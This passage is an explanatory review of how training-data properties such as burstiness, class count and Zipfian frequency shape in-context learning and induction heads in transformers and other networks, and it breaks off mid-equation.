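# How training data makes in-context learning and induction heads form, fail to form, or fade

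## In-context learning, in-weights learning and induction heads

A trained neural network does in-context learning (ICL) when it uses information in its current input to produce an answer, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model learns in context when it reads three English words with their French translations and then translates a fourth word in the same format. ICL drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Nobody had designed the transformer, GPT-3's type of network, or its training objective to produce ICL.

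One possible cause of ICL is the training data. To test this, researchers train small transformers from scratch on deliberately altered data, then check whether ICL appears and whether a particular circuit, the induction head, appears with it. Depending on the data, a network may acquire ICL abruptly, memorise answers instead, or acquire ICL and later lose it.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

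A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vectors, and later layers read the sum. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream.

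Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each layer has several, working in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives a larger share of attention to positions whose keys match more closely. The head then adds a mix of the values, weighted by those shares, to the current position's residual stream. Most transformers also have a feed-forward network, or MLP, in every layer that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

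### In-context and in-weights learning

In-weights learning (IWL) is answering from associations stored in the weights during training. For example, a language model tends to predict "Obama" after "Barack" because the pair occurred many times in its training data. Elhage and colleagues use this pair to illustrate what a transformer can store in the direct path from a token to the output, which the rest of the text does not influence. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) contrasts IWL with ICL and describes IWL as slow, because it takes many examples and weight updates.

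ICL can work from a single example. Suppose a letter introduces Marta Quillfeather, whose name appears nowhere in the training data, and the word "Marta" appears again two paragraphs later. If the model then confidently predicts "Quillfeather", it must have got the name from the letter.

In-weights and in-context learning can often produce the same prediction. If an article has already mentioned Barack Obama and "Barack" appears again, a network can predict "Obama" either from an association stored in its weights or from the earlier mention in the context. Since either method can achieve a low loss, the training objective alone does not determine which one the network learns, so the statistics of the data can affect the outcome.

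### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism for ICL in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. It consists of two heads. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, writes into each position which token came just before it. An induction head, in the later layer, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Take the sequence A B C A, where the model has to predict what comes next:

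| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Match with the current token, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing (start of text) | no |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | yes |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | no |
| 4 (current) | A | "C came before" | no |

First, the previous-token head attends from position 2 to position 1 and adds a record of A to the residual stream at position 2, which also contains the information that the token there is B. Next, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the previous-token head's records, not the tokens themselves, so the query matches position 2, where the record is A, rather than the first A at position 1. Finally, the induction head reads the token at position 2 and raises the logit of B.

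The circuit works for any tokens A and B, including random tokens that never appeared next to each other in training. Unlike a stored pair such as "Barack Obama", it doesn't rely on a record of which tokens go together.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well this account fits real heads in a comment published with Olsson, Elhage and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Scherlis replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the effect on the loss with that of removing the head. An exact "attend to the previous token" rule recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook circuit therefore describes the previous-token head almost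 completely but simplifies the induction head. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs in GPT-2 of a different kind of induction head, which copies the position of the earlier A and shifts it forward by one.

The circuit normally takes two attention layers because a head computes its attention to a position only from the vector at that position and the vector at the current one. In the first layer, the vector for B contains no information about the A before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output.

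*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do induction in principle, but only if its size grows with the length of the text. On sequences of length n, the product h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m the size of the vectors and p the number of bits of precision. With two layers, constant h and m suffice, and p need only grow like log n. The proof uses a problem in which one person holds a string of k bits and a second person needs to learn one of them, whose position only the second person knows. If only the first person can send a message, it must be at least k bits long. A small one-layer transformer that solved the induction task would let them use a shorter message, which is impossible.

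### Measuring induction heads and in-context learning

Identifying a circuit from the weights is hard in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying). The tokens are random so that stored associations don't help predict them.

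The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to the right place. In the form used by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, a random sequence x of length |x|, usually 50 tokens, appears twice in a row, and the score of head h in layer l is

$$\text{PS}^{(h,l)} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \alpha^{(h,l)}\big(x_i,\; x_{i-(|x|-1)}\big)$$

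where α(a, b) is the attention weight from token a to token b. The sum runs over the second copy. For a token at position i, the previous occurrence is at i − |x|, and the token after that occurrence is at i − |x| + 1, which is the index in the formula. A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention there. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives top scores between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head.

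The prefix-matching score measures only a head's attention. Olsson and colleagues studied a 13-billion-parameter model in which one head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, which is scored from −1 to 1.

Researchers commonly measure ICL in two ways. The first is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a prompt with a few worked examples, such as ten countries with their capitals followed by an eleventh country. The second is the fall in loss at later positions, since a model that uses context should predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the average loss at token 50 from the average loss at token 500, so a more negative number meant more ICL. Later authors often reverse the sign and call the result the token-loss difference.

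Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference can depend on different attention heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate, and disabled only heads that were strong in one role and not the other. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads hurt it badly. In models from 345 million parameters up, disabling induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank with size.

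Part of the explanation is that ordinary text repeats itself. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, attribute most of the gain at later positions to exact copying, and their experiments, like Yin and Steinhardt's, cast doubt on the idea that induction heads underlie all ICL. The token-loss difference is also a poor measure for comparing models. Olsson and colleagues got nearly the same value for a small two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, because the large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens and both then improve by a similar amount. Results about "in-context learning" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

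### The phase change in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured ICL by how much lower the loss was at token 500 than at token 50. In every model with more than one layer, this gap grew suddenly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed there (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump. The researchers called this sudden rise in ICL a phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little ICL.

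The predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the shared timing is only weak evidence that induction heads cause ICL. Layers may first learn to build on each other's output at that point, which would make several mechanisms possible, including induction heads. They therefore changed the architecture so that a head's key could blend the current token with the previous one, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. They also removed heads one at a time from small models. In models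 without MLPs, almost all ICL (again measured by loss at later positions) came from induction heads. In models with MLPs, they considered the evidence that induction heads account for most ICL only suggestive. *Reading Without a Reader* supports this caution, as it reports that removing the MLP in the top induction head's layer damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more.

For their large models, they ran no removal experiments and had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots per run to establish the timing, so the evidence was correlational. Their 2022 result is best read as showing causation in small models and as a hypothesis about large ones.

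### Burstiness, Zipfian frequency and task diversity

This doesn't explain why training on text produces such a circuit. Chan and colleagues suspected that the statistics of language were responsible, and two of the properties they singled out recur throughout later work.

Burstiness is the tendency of an item to appear several times in one context and rarely elsewhere. The surname of a village mayor, for example, may occur a dozen times in one news story, then not again for a million articles. Within that story, a model can predict the name well by looking back at its earlier occurrences.

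Zipfian frequency describes how unevenly items occur overall. If words are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the word at rank x is roughly proportional to 1/x^α, where α is the Zipf exponent. At α = 0, all words are equally common. At α = 1, which is close to the exponent for many languages, the 2nd word occurs 1/2 as often as the first, and the 1,000th occurs 1/1,000 as often. The word "the" therefore appears often enough in training for a network to store facts about it, but most words appear too rarely.

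Ordinary image classifiers train on classes that recur evenly and keep fixed labels, which favours IWL. Researchers who want ICL shuffle the labels in every training sequence, so that storing them in the weights doesn't help. Chan and colleagues placed language between these two cases, because words mostly keep their meanings but are often rare and bursty. They then varied these properties in the first controlled experiments on how training data affects ICL.

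Task diversity is the number of distinct tasks in the training data. If every document uses the same substitution cipher, with the key printed above the message, a network can memorize the cipher. If each document uses a new cipher, the network has to read the key. Experiments usually use simpler tasks, such as sets of regression weights, Markov chains (random processes in which each symbol depends on the one before) or mappings from items to labels.

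### Why experimenters retrain on altered data

Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model relies on that head at that moment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that this does not show that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Removing a head reveals even less about the data. Natural text is bursty, Zipfian and repetitive all at once, so we cannot tell from a model trained on it which property mattered. Saved checkpoints also show the order of events, but *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) classes that evidence as correlational too.

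An experimenter can make the missing comparison by training two networks with the same architecture and settings on data that differ in only one property. If induction heads form in only one network, and this holds when the experimenter repeats the runs from different random starting weights, the property caused the difference.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction scores rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The researchers replaced influential samples in that stretch with influential samples from earlier or later in training. Samples from every stage promoted induction heads more than random ones did, so the timing of the rise was not due to a sudden supply of text that promotes them.

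The method has weaknesses. Two runs on identical data can differ by chance, and Olsson and colleagues warned against reading much into small differences in loss between retrained models. It is also hard to change one property of the data at a time. For example, adding classes to a fixed amount of data makes each class rarer. Finally, a cause established in a two-layer network trained on artificial sequences may matter less in a language model.

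ICL and IWL both give the right answer on much of the training data, so experimenters tell them apart with evaluators, test sets on which only one strategy can succeed. To test for ICL, they give new items random labels that the network can learn only from the context. To test for IWL, they ask the network to label an item from training that does not appear in the context.

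## Burstiness, rare classes and Zipfian frequencies in the Omniglot experiments

Chan and colleagues ran their experiments on images instead of text, which let them control how often each item occurred and how tightly its occurrences clustered. They could also use tests from few-shot learning research, in which a network must classify a new kind of object from a handful of examples. Their dataset, Omniglot, is standard for such tests and contains 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class, labeled with a number.

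### The training sequences

Each training sequence consists of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query. The network has to predict the query's label, and only this prediction counts towards the loss. Labels stay fixed throughout training, so a letter with the label 821 in one sequence has that label in all of them. The network can therefore memorize the labels.

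In a bursty sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by picking the most common label. In an example from Chan and colleagues' slides, the labels 821 and 216 appear three times each, and 45 and 579 once each. If the query is another drawing of character 821, the network can recall the label from training, or it can find the similar images in the context and copy the label that follows them.

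In a non-bursty sequence, the images are random draws from the whole dataset. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears among the eight pairs in only about one sequence in 200, so the context rarely helps the model label the query.

The network was a transformer with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of 64 numbers, for a total of about 830,000 parameters. A small image network (a ResNet) turned each drawing into a vector and learned from scratch together with the transformer. Each run lasted 500,000 steps. Most conditions had five runs, but those testing within-class variation and Zipfian frequencies had three.

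### The two evaluators

For the ICL test, Chan and colleagues showed the network four drawings each of two characters it had never seen. They randomly labeled one character 0 and the other 1 in each sequence. In the IWL test, all nine images showed different training characters with their usual labels.

| Sequence | Context | Query | What gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training | query's class three times, another class three times, two others once | training class | context or weights |
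| Non-bursty training | random training classes | training class | almost always weights only |
| ICL test | two new classes, four times each, labelled 0 and 1 | one of the two new classes | context only |
| IWL test | eight training classes with their usual labels | a ninth training class | weights only |

In both tests the network computes a score for every label. In the IWL test any label could be correct, so chance is usually 1/1,600. In the ICL test the experimenters compared only the scores of labels 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2. If they had compared the scores of all labels, a network that copied one of the two context labels at random would have scored 50% and looked far better than chance.

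The labels 0 and 1 already belonged to two training characters. If anything, this made the ICL test harder, because the network had to attach the labels to new characters despite its stored associations. Chan and colleagues also ran the test with training characters relabelled as 0 and 1. Scores were only slightly higher than with new characters, so familiarity with the drawings helped little.

A network can solve a bursty sequence by either recalling or copying the label, so these tests can show which strategy it learned. Memorising is the better solution in the long run, though, because only 90% of the sequences are bursty in most of the experiments. A network that had memorised every label would get all the sequences right, while one that could only copy would fail on nearly all of the other 10%. When ICL appears anyway, the likely reason is that the network can learn to copy sooner than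 it can memorise 1,600 characters.

### Burstiness, number of classes, and changing labels

Raising the share of bursty sequences improved ICL and reduced IWL. In some runs, ICL was high early on and then declined while IWL rose. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) repeated this experiment with 13 kinds of network in *Is attention required for ICL?* and found that ICL does not appear without any bursty sequences. This is unsurprising, since copying then almost never helps during training.

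Next, Chan and colleagues kept 90% of sequences bursty and increased the number of classes from 100 to 1,600. ICL improved again and IWL fell. The network with 1,600 classes had memorised less even after the same number of exposures to each class, so the greater rarity of each class does not explain the whole drop in IWL.

Rotating each Omniglot character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and mirroring the results increased the number of classes to 12,800. ICL improved further and IWL fell further. This last step is harder to interpret than the others because a circle, for example, looks the same after a rotation but now has several labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from ambiguous labels instead of the number of classes.

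They tested the effect of ambiguous labels by giving each class several possible labels, then picking one at random for each sequence and using it throughout that sequence. Words are somewhat similar, since "bank" can refer to a river or to money but usually keeps one meaning within a document. More labels per class led to more ICL. With two equally likely labels, a network that relies on its weights can be right only half the time, while copying the label from a bursty context always works. IWL has no clear score in this condition because no single stored label is correct.

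Later work also found the many-classes effect. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities*, trained a similar 12-layer network on 200 to 1,600 Omniglot classes. ICL improved with more classes, and they saw none with 200, 400 or 600. Burstiness alone was therefore not enough, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that ICL needs both bursty sequences and many classes.

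### Why harder generalisation favours ICL

Most surprisingly, greater variation within classes tended to increase ICL and reduce IWL, even though a network that copies has to recognise that two different drawings show the same character. In the easiest condition, each class was a single image that never changed. In the middle conditions, Chan and colleagues added fresh random noise to that image every time it appeared. In the hardest, they used all 20 drawings of each character.

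To answer from its weights, the network must assign any drawing it gets to one of 1,600 classes. To answer from a bursty context, it only has to decide which of four classes looks most like the query. Variation in the drawings makes both tasks harder, especially the first. Going from 100 classes to 1,600 also makes answering from the weights harder, while a bursty context still contains four classes.

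This benefit has a limit, because a network can't copy a label if it can't match different drawings of the same character. Chan and colleagues note that the difficulty of generalising within a class caps both scores, and that the full set of drawings was the hardest case.

Bratulić and colleagues tested whether making memorisation harder promotes ICL, without adding classes. In 20% of all sequences, they replaced the query's label with that of another class. If the sequence was bursty, they made the same change to the query class's examples in the context. ICL then emerged with as few as 200 classes, and IWL developed more slowly. They attribute this to the harder IWL task, but the change also favoured ICL more directly, because copying the label from an altered bursty context gives the right answer while a memorised label gives the wrong one. The experiment shows that ICL doesn't require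 rare classes, but it doesn't isolate difficulty as the cause.

In other experiments, they made the three context examples of the query's class exact copies of the query image, and ICL became stronger and more stable than with three different drawings. A single exact copy in the context was enough, so high burstiness was not essential. These findings are compatible with the result on variation because exact copies remove variation only within a sequence. They make matching easy there, but over the whole of training the network still meets many drawings of each character, so memorising stays hard. In Chan and colleagues' easiest condition, a class looked the same everywhere, which made both matching and memorising easy.

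Exact copies mattered even more on photographs. Bratulić and colleagues tried three other image collections: CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals), Caltech-101 (objects) and DTD (textures). With ordinary bursty sequences, ICL did not emerge on any of them. With exact copies, it emerged on all three, and final IWL was about the same. The researchers suggest that photographs of one class differ too much for the network to learn what counts as a match from burstiness alone. But these collections also had only 80, 91 and 37 training classes, and ICL was weak or absent on Omniglot too when there were few classes. Ordinary bursty sequences may have failed for either reason.

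### Zipfian frequencies and the coexistence of both strategies

In the experiments so far, every class was equally common, and networks acquired one strategy at the expense of the other. Large language models have both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that uneven frequencies make this possible, because a network could memorise the common classes but would still need the context for the rest.

They used the 12,800-class dataset with 90% bursty sequences and drew the classes from a Zipfian distribution. With N classes ranked from most to least common, the probability of the class at rank x is

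$$p(x) = \frac{1/x^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} 1/k^{\alpha}}$$

The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. For α = 1 and N = 12,800, the sum is about 10.03, so the most common class accounts for 1/10.03 of the draws, or 10%. The top ten classes account for (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10.03 = 2.93/10.03, or 29%. The other 12,790 classes make up the remaining 71%, and the rarest appears about once in 128,000 draws.

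For α = 3 the sum is only 1.20, so the most common class accounts for 83% of the draws, and the top three account for (1 + 1/8 + 1/27)/1.20, or 97%. The tenth class appears about once in 1,200 draws.

Chan and colleagues measured IWL separately for the ten most common classes and for all others, and averaged the scores over the last 100,000 training steps. The exponents they discuss are 0, 1 and 3:

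| α | Share of top class | Share of top three | Share of top ten | ICL | IWL, ten most common classes | IWL, all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.02% | 0.08% | high | none | chance |
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 29% | high | high | chance |
| 3 | 83% | 97% | 99.6% | lost | reduced | chance |

As α rose, ICL declined and IWL of the common classes increased. Near α = 1, the same network had high levels of both. IWL fell at α = 3 because the test covered ten classes, and seven of them together made up less than 3% of the training draws.

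The networks did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent, but the score for these classes is an average over almost 12,800 classes with very different frequencies. At α = 1, the class at rank 11 accounts for 0.9% of draws, over a thousand times as many as the class at rank 12,800. A network could have memorised several dozen classes just outside the top ten without visibly raising the average.

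The coexistence at α = 1 also depends partly on how one scores ICL. When Chan and colleagues counted all labels as possible answers instead of just 0 and 1, the α = 1 networks did noticeably worse on the ICL test, though still significantly better than chance. They often gave a label that wasn't in the context, but when limited to the two context labels, they usually gave the right one. The networks could therefore use either the context or information stored in their weights, but they did not reliably use the context when all labels were possible answers.

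Word frequencies also have an exponent close to 1. Chan and colleagues call the match intriguing but warn that the best exponent may depend on the training setup, so the match doesn't establish that language has the ideal skew. A later experiment supports their warning.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained transformers with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs inside the layers. The context contained seven items and seven labels, with each label three positions after its item, and there were ten possible answers. When the Zipf exponent α was 0, the networks were nearly perfect on the ICL test and at chance on the IWL test. When α was above 1, they did well on the IWL test and poorly on the ICL test.

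At α = 1, about half of the networks learned the task and half stayed at chance. Across all exponents, 6.7% of the networks scored above chance on both tests. All of these were trained at α = 1, and they scored poorly. They had memorised some items and otherwise picked a random label from the context, which is right about one time in seven instead of one in ten.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield got much better results with a different mixture, drawing half of the queries from a uniform distribution and half from a Zipfian one with α = 2. Of 50 networks, 31 then did well on both tests. Training seems to need enough repetition of some items and enough variety among the others. A Zipfian distribution with α = 1 provided both in Chan and colleagues' setup but not in this one. The two halves also had to be mixed during training. Networks that trained on the uniform half first learned ICL, then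 lost it while acquiring IWL on the skewed half. Networks that trained in the opposite order lost IWL.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave human volunteers a version of the same task and found a similar trade-off. People who trained on uniform frequencies scored 86% on the ICL test and 7% on the IWL test. Those who trained at α = 4 scored 17% and 97%. Repetition and variety therefore influence people as well as transformers, which is relevant to Chan and colleagues' further claim that the architecture matters as well as the data.

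### The failure of recurrent networks

Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two older designs, the recurrent neural network (RNN) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An RNN reads a sequence one element at a time and summarises everything so far in a fixed-size vector called its state. An LSTM is an RNN with gates that control what the state keeps and discards. Unlike an attention head, neither can access earlier elements directly.

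Chan and colleagues compared transformers, plain RNNs and LSTMs, all trained on 1,600 classes with 90% bursty sequences. They tested each architecture with 2 and with 12 layers, and tried 15 random combinations of learning rate and warm-up time at each depth, for 90 runs in total. They matched the networks for depth and width, and roughly for size. The 12-layer LSTM had about 628,000 parameters, a quarter fewer than the transformer. No RNN or LSTM scored above chance on the ICL test. Their IWL was no better than the transformers' and sometimes slightly worse, so they had not simply put more of their capacity into memorising.

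The result shows only that recurrent networks of this size did not acquire ICL on these data with this training procedure. It does not show that ICL requires attention, and several later experiments contradict that claim.

### In-context learning without attention

Lee and colleagues ran the closest replication, with 1,512 training runs on Omniglot across 13 architectures and varying shares of bursty sequences. In the best runs, every architecture except LightConv, a simple convolutional network, showed ICL. Plain RNNs, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs) all showed it when 90% or 100% of sequences were bursty, and GRUs also did at 50%. This contradicts Chan and colleagues' finding. On average, however, the recurrent networks failed, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky settings in their search. Chan and colleagues ran only 30 runs for each recurrent design, so they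 could easily have missed such rare cases.

Lee and colleagues also gave the networks tasks that they could not solve by memorising, because every prompt contained a new problem. In one, the prompt paired symbols at random and the network had to recall a symbol's partner. In another, the network had to infer a linear function from examples. All 13 architectures learned the easier versions of these tasks. So a recurrent network can learn in context when it cannot memorise, and part of the difficulty on Omniglot is that it can.

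RetNet, a recent alternative to the transformer, was among the best performers on the tasks that required ICL, yet on Omniglot it acquired ICL in only 2 of 108 runs. Knowing that a network is a transformer is also not enough to predict whether it will tend towards ICL. When half of the sequences were bursty, a transformer built like the language model Llama 2 showed a strong tendency towards ICL, but one built like GPT-2 did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that the way Llama 2 encodes positions is responsible.

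State-space models are another alternative to attention. Like RNNs, they compress the past into a running state, but their update rules make training on long sequences efficient. Park, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* that the state-space model Mamba performed about as well as transformers on standard in-context regression and better on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few relevant bits add up to an odd number. A hybrid of Mamba and attention did better than either on tasks where each did poorly alone.

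A network can learn in context without attention or a running state. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which receive the whole sequence at once as one long vector. Their classification task resembled Chan and colleagues', but used clusters of random points in place of characters and had 32 fixed labels. With 2,048 clusters, eight examples in the context and enough computation, the MLPs reached nearly zero loss, as transformers did. Like transformers, they memorised when there were few clusters and learned in context when there were many, though they needed somewhat more clusters to make the switch.

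In a regression task, plain MLPs failed to learn once the context exceeded 26 examples. A variant called the MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across positions and across features, did not have this problem. Tong and Pehlevan compared the networks only on artificial tasks with unlimited fresh data, and they expect transformers to have an advantage when data are scarce.

The sudden onset of ICL that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads also occurs in models without attention. Lee and colleagues trained their architectures on short children's stories, and most showed an abrupt improvement in the token-loss difference. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) reports the same for a GRU trained on a small artificial language task. The GRU's final loss at each position was nearly the same as a transformer's. A GRU has no attention heads, so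 it can't contain an induction head and must reduce its loss by some other mechanism, which remains unidentified.

### In-context learning in simulated chemistry

The most distant example from a transformer is a simulated mixture of chemicals. In *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) used a network of chemical species that convert into one another. The input z lists all the context items and the query in one vector, and sets the rate of each reaction r:

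$$k_r = \sigma(b_r + \mathbf{K}_r^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{z})$$

Training adjusts the number b_r and the vector K_r, and the function σ keeps the rate positive. The reactions run until the concentrations stop changing, and a final linear step uses the concentrations to identify which context item matches the query.

The smallest case has two context items, z₁ and z₂, a query z_q, and two species, A and B. At the end, the share of A is exp(**A**·z) divided by exp(**A**·z) + exp(**B**·z), where **A** and **B** are learned vectors. The network should produce mostly A when z₁ matches the query and mostly B when z₂ does. Each match can occur in two ways, since the matching item can be the larger or the smaller of the two numbers. Two vectors can't cover all four situations, and accuracy stayed around 50%. With three species, the network had more vectors and succeeded. Floyd and colleagues call the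 mechanism subspace projection. Unlike an attention head, the system never compares the query with the context items one by one.

Larger networks of this kind reached nearly 100% accuracy on classes absent from training. They could handle at most about as many context items as there were species.

Training data also affected what the chemical networks learned. With few classes and little variation within each class, they did well on new examples of familiar classes but badly on new classes, so they had memorised the training classes. Adding classes did not help when there were only 250 training samples, because the networks overfitted. The task is easier than the Omniglot one because the output only has to indicate which context item matches, without retrieving a label.

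### What remains of the architecture claim

ICL does not require attention, and the data also influences networks of very different designs. Chan and colleagues' claim still holds for how reliably a network acquires ICL when it could also memorise. In Lee and colleagues' Omniglot runs, several transformers and newer alternatives learned ICL within 10,000 steps. Recurrent networks usually memorised, and in the rare runs where they learned ICL, they needed more than 30,000 steps. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also found no effective ICL in LSTMs or MLPs on the task that their two-layer transformers learned. This is compatible with Tong and Pehlevan's success with MLPs, because Tong and Pehlevan used far more labels and gave the networks ample computation. Their MLPs at first only guessed between the labels in the context and needed more computation to do better.

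A theoretical result suggests why attention has this advantage. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied a version of in-context regression in which the network may first have to find the relevant earlier input. If it can find that input by position, state-space models improve at the same rate as attention while using less memory. But if it has to find the input by content, the state-space models they analysed need an exponentially larger width to do as well as attention.

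This is because attention retains all the earlier inputs and can select among them once the query arrives, while a state-space model has to store every candidate separately in its state before then. Arda and colleagues prove this for simplified models, and their experiments with practical transformers and Mamba-2 are consistent with it. An Omniglot query requires finding an input by content among only eight images, so a recurrent network can in principle manage it, as Lee and colleagues' best runs did.

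## How an induction head forms and why it forms suddenly

Chan and colleagues measured what their networks could do, but the inner workings of a 12-layer transformer with eight heads per layer are hard to analyze. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) therefore rebuilt the experiment with two attention heads and artificial data, making it possible to follow each part of the circuit through training.

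### A smaller version of the Omniglot experiment

Reddy replaced the handwritten characters with random points. Each of K classes has a centre μ, a vector of 63 random numbers, and every item of that class is a noisy copy of the centre:

$$x = \frac{\mu + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here η is fresh random noise and ε sets the within-class variation. A sequence contains N items, each followed by its label, and then a query. The K classes share L labels, which stay fixed throughout training. In a bursty sequence, B of the N items belong to the query's class. The defaults were L = 32, N = 8, ε = 0.1 and a Zipf exponent α of 0.

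The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP classifier, which receives the final vector at the query's position and picks one of the L labels. The classifier is deep enough to memorise all the classes, so the network can succeed with either strategy.

This small network reproduced Chan and colleagues' main results. More classes, more copies of the query's class and more within-class variation all increased ICL and reduced IWL. At α = 1 the network acquired both, though it memorised only the common classes.

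Reddy's network always ended up memorising if any of the sequences were non-bursty, whereas Chan and colleagues saw ICL when 90% of sequences were bursty. Reddy expected memorisation because it is the better long-run solution on such data. Chan and colleagues' networks may also have been moving towards memorisation, as ICL was already declining in some runs.

The network had the capacity to learn both strategies. When Reddy mixed in sequences with new classes and random labels while keeping some non-bursty sequences, only a network with both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) could reach zero loss, and the network learned both.

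### The race between memorising and copying

Reddy argues that the network learns the two strategies, memorising and ICL, independently and at different speeds. Whichever lowers the loss first leaves little error for the other to correct. More classes and more within-class variation slow memorising, while more copies in the context speed up ICL by giving each sequence more demonstrations.

The same account also explains the effect of skewed class frequencies. At α = 1, the network quickly memorises the common classes, but the many rare ones keep the loss high until the network learns to copy. After that, the loss is near zero on every class and memorising stops. When α is well above 1, the rare classes appear too seldom to contribute enough loss for ICL to develop.

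An alternative explanation is that networks learn ICL when they run out of capacity to memorise. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tested this with a one-layer transformer. Each input vector contained both an item and its label, so the network didn't need a previous-token head. The context contained 100 item-label pairs, with only two possible labels.

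They simplified the network to an MLP that memorises and an attention head that copies, with the two outputs added together. Two numbers describe the head: β, the strength with which it matches the query to similar items, and w, the weight it gives to the labels it finds. Early in training these change as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

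c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on the MLP's progress. As the MLP memorises, c₁ falls, and ICL develops more slowly because c₁ multiplies both equations. ICL never appears if the MLP memorises everything first, because c₁ reaches zero, but if the MLP can't memorise everything, c₁ stays positive and ICL eventually appears, however slowly. The attention head hardly affects the MLP until ICL has appeared.

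This explains why results vary so much between runs near the tipping point. With about 10,000 item-label pairs in the training set, some of Nguyen and Reddy's runs ended in ICL and others in IWL, with few in between. The time ICL takes to appear depends exponentially on the initial values of w and β, so small differences in the starting weights can determine which one a run ends in. In their network, the outcome depended on which developed faster, but they note that capacity could be the limit in other architectures.

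Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived how much memorising slows an induction head in two-layer transformers. Suppose a fraction f_r of the tokens are so rare that the network never sees them twice. The other tokens each have a usual partner, as "Alan" might have "Turing", but with probability f_v a different token follows. Once the network has memorised the usual partners, the gradient for the induction head (the slope of the loss, which sets how fast the weights change) shrinks by the factor

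$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

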